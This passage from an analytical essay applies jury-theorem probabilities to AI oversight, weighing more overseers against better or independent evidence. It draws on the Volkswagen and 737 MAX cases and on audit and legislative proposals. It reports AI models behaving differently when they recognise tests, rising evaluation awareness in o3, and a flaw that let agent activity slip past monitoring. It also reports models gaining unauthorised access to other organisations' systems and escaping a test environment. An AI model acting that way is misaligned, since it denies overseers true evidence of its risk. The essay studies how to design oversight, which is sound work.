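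If overseers are only modestly competent at reading the evidence, adding more of them helps even without new evidence. If the evidence is reliable 90% of the time and each overseer reads it correctly 60% of the time, one overseer is right 58% of the time, a majority of nine is right 69% of the time, and a majority of twenty-five is right 78% of the time. The gain would be smaller if the overseers shared an unsuitable method.

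Time limits what each overseer can read. METR spent about six person-months, split among several people, examining the research of a whole company, Anthropic. A second team might notice something in the same records that METR missed. It would help most where the records are long and confusing, and least where METR had already established what they contained.

### How often the evidence might mislead

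There seems to be no published estimate of *c* for the materials that AI developers supply. The values of 0.8 and 0.9 in the worked examples are illustrative. Estimating *c* would require past cases in which the truth later became clear, along with the evidence that overseers had at the time. Someone would then have to judge, without hindsight, what an ideal reader would have concluded from that evidence.

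Finding errors in the shared materials is not enough to estimate how likely they are to lead an ideal reader to the wrong verdict about catastrophe. METR found serious faults in the argument of Anthropic's February report but agreed that the risk was very low. It thought the public August report understated the acceleration but agreed that the risk from the July models was low. These reports may have misled readers about particular facts without leading an ideal reader to the wrong verdict. METR's agreement doesn't prove the verdicts were right either, since METR could be wrong for the same reasons as Anthropic.

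Outside readers also cannot detect every omission. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz found the August report moderately reassuring overall, assuming the company was not silently leaving out the worst of what it knew. A company that disclosed everything it knew could still supply misleading evidence, as the unnoticed classifier gap illustrates.

The record is also too short to establish a high value of *c*. Even if a third of developers' files were misleading, seven sound files in a row would occur about 6% of the time. Files from the same company may share faults, which would make seven of them less informative than seven unrelated cases. If all seven systems were safe, the record would not show how reliable the evidence about dangerous systems is.

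## Adding evidence compared with adding overseers

If each body of evidence has a reliability of 0.9, three overseers who each read a separate body perfectly reach a correct majority with probability 0.972. Perfect readers who all share one body are right with probability 0.9, however many there are. Separate evidence makes an even bigger difference to how far a unanimous verdict can be trusted. If one system in ten is dangerous, unanimous "safe" verdicts based on one shared body leave at least a 1.2% chance of danger, regardless of the number of overseers. "Safe" verdicts from perfect readers of two separate bodies leave a 0.14% chance, and from three bodies 0.015%. A regulator who releases a system only when the chance of danger is below 0.1% would therefore need "safe" verdicts from all three.

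Bodies of evidence are separate in this sense only if learning that one is misleading does not make another more likely to be misleading, for someone who already knows the state. Two test reports by different authors are not separate if both rely on the same faulty log.

### Evidence that never runs out

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a best case called unlimited evidence generation, in which, for example, several doctors each run their own test on a patient for a virus. Condorcet's conclusion then holds if the tests are usually right and err independently given the state, as with Dietrich and List's jurors who each bring a new item of evidence. The encyclopedia suggests that this may be the only case in which very large groups are infallible.

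However, a hidden property of the thing being tested can make every test unreliable. Something about the patient's body might affect all the virus tests this way, and the liquid's acidity might do the same to all the chemical tests. In either case, adding more doctors or chemists would not help.

Even a rare property of this kind matters. Suppose that it makes every test misleading in one case in twenty, and that the tests otherwise err independently, so that each still has an overall reliability of 0.9. The majority verdict of three perfect readers of three tests is then right with probability 0.942 instead of 0.972, and further tests cannot raise this above 0.95. After three "safe" verdicts, the chance of danger is 0.7% instead of 0.015%.

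If an AI system recognises tests and behaves well during them, the most useful new evidence is the kind that this tendency would not distort. For example, logs of the system's ordinary work may reveal behaviour that it avoids in tests, unless it also behaves differently when it suspects that someone is reading the logs.

### Two more overseers or better evidence

Suppose that a regulator can either appoint two more overseers or raise the reliability of the shared evidence from 0.9 to 0.95. The accuracy formula for common evidence gives these results:

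| Present panel | Accuracy now | With two more overseers | With better evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 overseer, reading competence 0.7 | 0.660 | 0.727 | 0.680 |
| 3 overseers, reading competence 0.7 | 0.727 | 0.770 | 0.756 |
| 5 overseers, reading competence 0.7 | 0.770 | 0.799 | 0.803 |
| 9 overseers, reading competence 0.7 | 0.821 | 0.837 | 0.861 |
| 3 overseers, reading competence 0.9 | 0.878 | 0.893 | 0.925 |

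When a panel is small and its overseers read evidence poorly, adding overseers helps more than improving the evidence. With five or more such overseers, improving the evidence helps more. If the overseers read evidence well, improving it already helps more with a panel of three.

Let *M* again be the probability that the majority matches the ideal reading. If two more overseers raise *M* by *g*, accuracy rises by (2*c* − 1)*g*. If better evidence raises *c* by *d*, accuracy rises by *d*(2*M* − 1). A panel that often misreads its evidence has an *M* not far above one half, so its accuracy rises by only a small fraction of *d*. A panel that rarely misreads its evidence already has an *M* close to one, so more overseers can raise it only slightly.

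If overseers have a reading competence of 0.7, *c* must rise from 0.9 by 7.5 percentage points to match the gain from adding two overseers to a panel of three, but by only 2.1 points for a panel of nine. For three overseers with a competence of 0.9, a rise of 1.6 points is enough. For a single overseer with a competence of 0.7, no rise is enough, because even perfect evidence would raise accuracy only to 0.7.

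The regulator should therefore add overseers while the panel still often misreads the evidence it has, and look for new evidence once the panel seldom does. The rate at which overseers agree roughly indicates which situation applies. If two equally good overseers who share only the evidence agree 58% of the time, their competence is about 0.7, and if they agree 82% of the time, it is about 0.9. The regulator can measure this rate without learning which systems were dangerous. Overseers who share a mistaken method also agree often, so frequent agreement does not prove that they read the evidence well. But in that case, too, adding more overseers of the same kind would help little.

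The two options may not cost the same. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) estimates very loosely that a limited audit of one AI system could cost $300,000 to $600,000, and a longer one, with access to internal documents and staff, $1 million or more. One deeper audit could therefore cost as much as two or three limited ones. Nobody has measured how much a deeper audit improves the evidence. But if three skilled overseers have already read the existing file, a deeper audit would need to raise reliability by less than two points to be worth more than two further readings.

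New evidence can also make a file harder to read. Suppose that raising the evidence's reliability to 0.95 makes the file so long that each overseer's competence falls from 0.7 to 0.65. Nine overseers are then right with probability 0.795, down from 0.821 with the less reliable evidence.

### Overseers who each hold part of the evidence

A panel with several separate sources of evidence can lose accuracy by counting verdicts instead of pooling the evidence. Suppose one overseer has evidence with a reliability of 0.95, and two others have separate evidence with a reliability of 0.7 each. If all three read their evidence perfectly, their majority is right 88.9% of the time. A single perfect reader who saw all three bodies of evidence would be right 95% of the time, because the best evidence outweighs the other two even when both contradict it.

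When an overseer shares a source in discussion, the causal diagram gains arrows from that source to the other overseers' verdicts. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, this makes the judges more alike, but it bases each judge's verdict on more sources. Dietrich and Spiekermann also treat deliberation as important. In their model a group of any size can be wrong, so discussion and education may both be crucial, whereas a large group in Condorcet's model is infallible without them.

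The benefit depends on what the overseers choose to share. In Bauer and Haret's model of partial readers, the judges first vote on the evidence they have drawn. Every judge who disagrees with the majority then discloses all their evidence for the minority view, while those who agree with the majority disclose nothing. Everyone takes the new evidence into account and votes again, and this repeats until no dissenter has anything to add.

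This rule explains the unanimous error in the earlier example with three judges. The dissenter disclosed two reassuring items, while the two judges who had rightly said "dangerous" kept their alarming items private.

Bauer and Haret prove that in a very large group such errors can become almost certain. Take a file of a hundred documents, of which sixty point to danger and forty to safety, and let each overseer read the same odd number of documents chosen at random:

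| Documents each overseer reads | First vote | After one round | Final verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39 or fewer | dangerous | safe | safe |
| 41 to 63 | dangerous | safe | dangerous |
| 69 or more | dangerous | dangerous | dangerous |

In the first row, the dissenters between them hold all forty reassuring documents and disclose them. Nobody has read more than 39 alarming ones, so everybody switches to "safe" and the discussion ends. In the second row, a few overseers have read more than forty alarming documents and still say "dangerous". They are now the dissenters, so they disclose all sixty alarming documents, and everyone else switches back to "dangerous". A discussion limited to one round would end with the wrong answer.

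Real panels are too small for these results to hold exactly. If nine overseers each read 39 documents, no one dissents about six times in ten, and the correct first vote stands. If the first vote is wrong, the same process can correct it, because the dissenters are then the ones who have read the alarming documents. Bauer and Haret found a related effect in simulations where judges drew few items. Groups did better if the evidence for the right answer was slightly less prominent than the rest, because supporters of that answer then tended to start as a minority and spoke up.

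A regulator could avoid the problem by requiring every overseer to disclose all its evidence, whichever side it supports. Everyone would then see that alarming documents outnumber reassuring ones by sixty to forty. But even complete sharing can only bring the panel to the ideal reading of the file, which is correct by definition in Bauer and Haret's model but may be wrong in reality. Most of the documents in a file might point to safety only because nobody ran the test that would have revealed the danger.

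### Sources outside the developer's account

Developers hold the models, data and logs that evaluators need. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) write in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that developers therefore largely control what evaluators assess, who does the testing and what the public learns. A new source of evidence is more likely to be separate from the developer's account if the developer has little say over its contents.

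An overseer who tests a model through an ordinary interface chooses the questions, but the developer usually chooses which version of the model to provide. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites research suggesting that testing only a model's outputs detects too few risks. Interpreting the results reliably may require access to the model's training data, its inner workings, or information about how the company uses it.

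Versions of a model saved during training can show what is hidden in the final version. GovAI reports that during one stage of training OpenAI's o3, the rate at which the model voiced awareness of being evaluated rose from 2% to over 20%. A model may later stop voicing such thoughts but still have them, so an evaluator who sees only the released version could miss the change. Automated tests can miss faults even in a version that is clearly faulty. Anthropic's automated tests did not detect severe misalignment in one experimental model that was strongly inclined to join a simulated cyberattack.

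*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports firm academic agreement that deeper access to models and organisations allows more outside scrutiny. It also notes that developers have not adopted all the secure arrangements already possible.

Inspecting a company's systems can reveal faults the company does not know about and could not have disclosed. In a three-week pilot at Anthropic in March 2026, a METR evaluator found that changing a single setting could make the company's monitoring misclassify the activity of internal AI agents, making that activity much less likely to be checked. A second overseer who read Anthropic's description of the monitoring would probably not have found the flaw, because it was hard to see without specific knowledge of the company's systems.

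Staff can point out what a report omits. GovAI expects some employees to tell evaluators working in the same building about concerns they have not raised with management. However, staff may share the company's assumptions, or fear losing their jobs if they speak openly. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose protected channels for whistleblowers and, for the most demanding audits, rewards for disclosing secret uses of computing power.

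Incident reports describe what a system has done, so they do not depend on the developer having thought of the right test. Illinois has joined California and New York in including incident reporting in its frontier AI law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). But developers can report only what they notice. During Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, models gained unauthorised access to three other organisations' systems, and the company did not detect this at first.

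Open-weight models are the source of evidence that depends least on the developer. Studying one helps with an unreleased model only if the two share faults. Finding a danger in the open-weight model is then a good reason to look for it in the unreleased one, but finding none is weak evidence about abilities the unreleased model has gained since.

### Which proposals would add evidence

Brundage and colleagues grade audits by how much they rely on what the company says. At the lowest of their four levels, auditors test a system through an interface for a few weeks and accept most of the company's statements without checking them. At the second level, they rely mainly on direct evidence. They repeat a sample of the company's own tests, interview staff and check that the model they examined is the one in use. Second-level audits can expose careless practice and selective reporting of favourable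 results, but not a well-hidden training run.

At the third level, auditors can examine any part of the company for years, and someone other than the company pays them. The fourth is meant to withstand deliberate deception, and would use several independently selected teams with no shared dependencies, unannounced inspections, and hardware that records how the company uses its computers. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues recommended the first level for all frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They considered the fourth infeasible at the time. Requiring teams with no shared dependencies comes close to the classical premise of independence, but a model that recognises tests could still mislead every team.

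Proposals in the US Congress differ in how much evidence they would add. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act that would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use and before release. This would cover the period when outsiders can learn least. The draft's sponsors also want mandatory incident reports (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Most of the measures would take effect only after 18 months.

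Two rival bills, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act, would rely on independent verification organisations, which are licensed private evaluators. The White House has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors. Licensing or hiring more evaluators adds evidence only if they see or test something that others have not.

The same distinction applies to state laws. Kalkar and colleagues report that California passed a law in September 2026 that lets organisations earn official verifier status but does not require any developer to use a verifier. Illinois will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. An annual audit guarantees at least one outside review, but how much new evidence it produces will depend on what the auditor can access.

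### Diesel cars and the 737 MAX

American regulators measured the emissions of Volkswagen's diesel cars in a laboratory, where each car followed a fixed cycle of speeds on rollers. Volkswagen's software recognised the cycle from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and ran the emission controls at full strength only during the test. The cars passed, and they would also have passed at ten more laboratories using the same cycle.

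In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University published emissions measurements made on the road with portable equipment. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, and a Passat 5 to 20 times, although both had met the standard in the laboratory. A BMW in the same study mostly stayed within the limit on the road, so testing outdoors did not by itself explain the excess.

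The road measurements did not reveal the cause. Volkswagen first blamed technical problems and recalled cars to update their software. California's regulator then tested recalled cars and found that they still emitted too much, and regulators threatened not to approve the next year's models. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015. One team had exposed the discrepancy with a different kind of test, but getting an explanation took an authority that could refuse approval.

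The certification of the Boeing 737 MAX is closer to the case of many overseers with one file. The US Federal Aviation Administration certified the aircraft in March 2017 and left much of the detailed work to Boeing employees authorised to act on its behalf. Authorities in other countries relied heavily on the American certification when they approved the aircraft, as international agreements encouraged them to.

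Two 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, false readings from a single sensor caused a flight-control system called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had made MCAS more powerful during development. A review panel with members from ten aviation authorities reported in October 2019 that MCAS had not been evaluated as a complete function in the certification documents. An authority that relied on those documents was therefore unlikely to recognise the danger. The European authority carried out its own review and test flights before it let the aircraft fly again in January 2021.

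In both cases, more approvals of the same kind would have added little. The two cases do not show how often this happens. People remember them because the evidence misled the authorities, and nobody had a reason to investigate cases where the shared evidence was sound.

### What more overseers can contribute

The 737 MAX also shows an advantage of having several authorities, which is that a country with its own authority did not have to wait for the United States. After the second crash, China grounded the aircraft on 11 March 2019, the European Union on 12 March, and the United States on 13 March. Similarly, if several governments can each block an AI system in their own territory, one slow or reluctant government cannot stop the others from acting.

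The ceiling on adding overseers applies to a fixed body of evidence, but overseers who can ask questions may add to that evidence. In July 2026 OpenAI's internal models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. According to GovAI, they asked how OpenAI had assembled the data it gave them and requested a fuller set of transcripts to make up for gaps in the first. But they could not question the model involved, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

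Suppose that a developer's file is misleading one time in ten, and that each overseer has a one-in-five chance of asking the question that exposes the fault. If overseers read the evidence perfectly, a single overseer is right 92% of the time. If nine overseers choose their questions independently, and one exposure is enough to convince the rest, they are right 98.7% of the time. If all nine ask the same question, they are right 92% of the time, the same as one overseer. The improvement comes from new evidence, but the regulator may not know which question to ask and may be able to get that evidence only by appointing overseers who think differently.

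Having several overseers also offers protection if a developer or government gains control of one. Suppose that the captured overseer clears every system, and that the others have a reading competence of 0.7 and evidence with a reliability of 0.9. A captured overseer working alone stops no dangerous systems. A majority vote among three overseers, one of them captured, stops 45% of them, compared with 73% if none is captured. With nine overseers, the figures are 73% and 82%. If a government closes one overseer, the others can also continue.

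This protection fails if the same company can influence all of them. Kalkar and colleagues warn that independent evaluation currently relies on the goodwill of a few companies, and that working inside a company on its terms can make evaluators more dependent on it. They therefore recommend separating those who pay for an evaluation from those who carry it out. A developer free to choose its evaluators could even benefit from having more of them available. If it commissioned nine of the overseers with a competence of 0.7 and published only a favourable verdict, it could get clearance for 96% of dangerous systems.

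Security also limits how many teams a developer will admit. Every evaluator with deep access learns things that could help competitors or attackers, so a government may be able to get such access for one team but not for nine. Brundage and colleagues propose that, for audits at their third level, an oversight body receive the unredacted reports and be able to inspect the audit itself. This body could catch mistakes in how the auditors interpreted difficult evidence without sending another team into the developer's systems.
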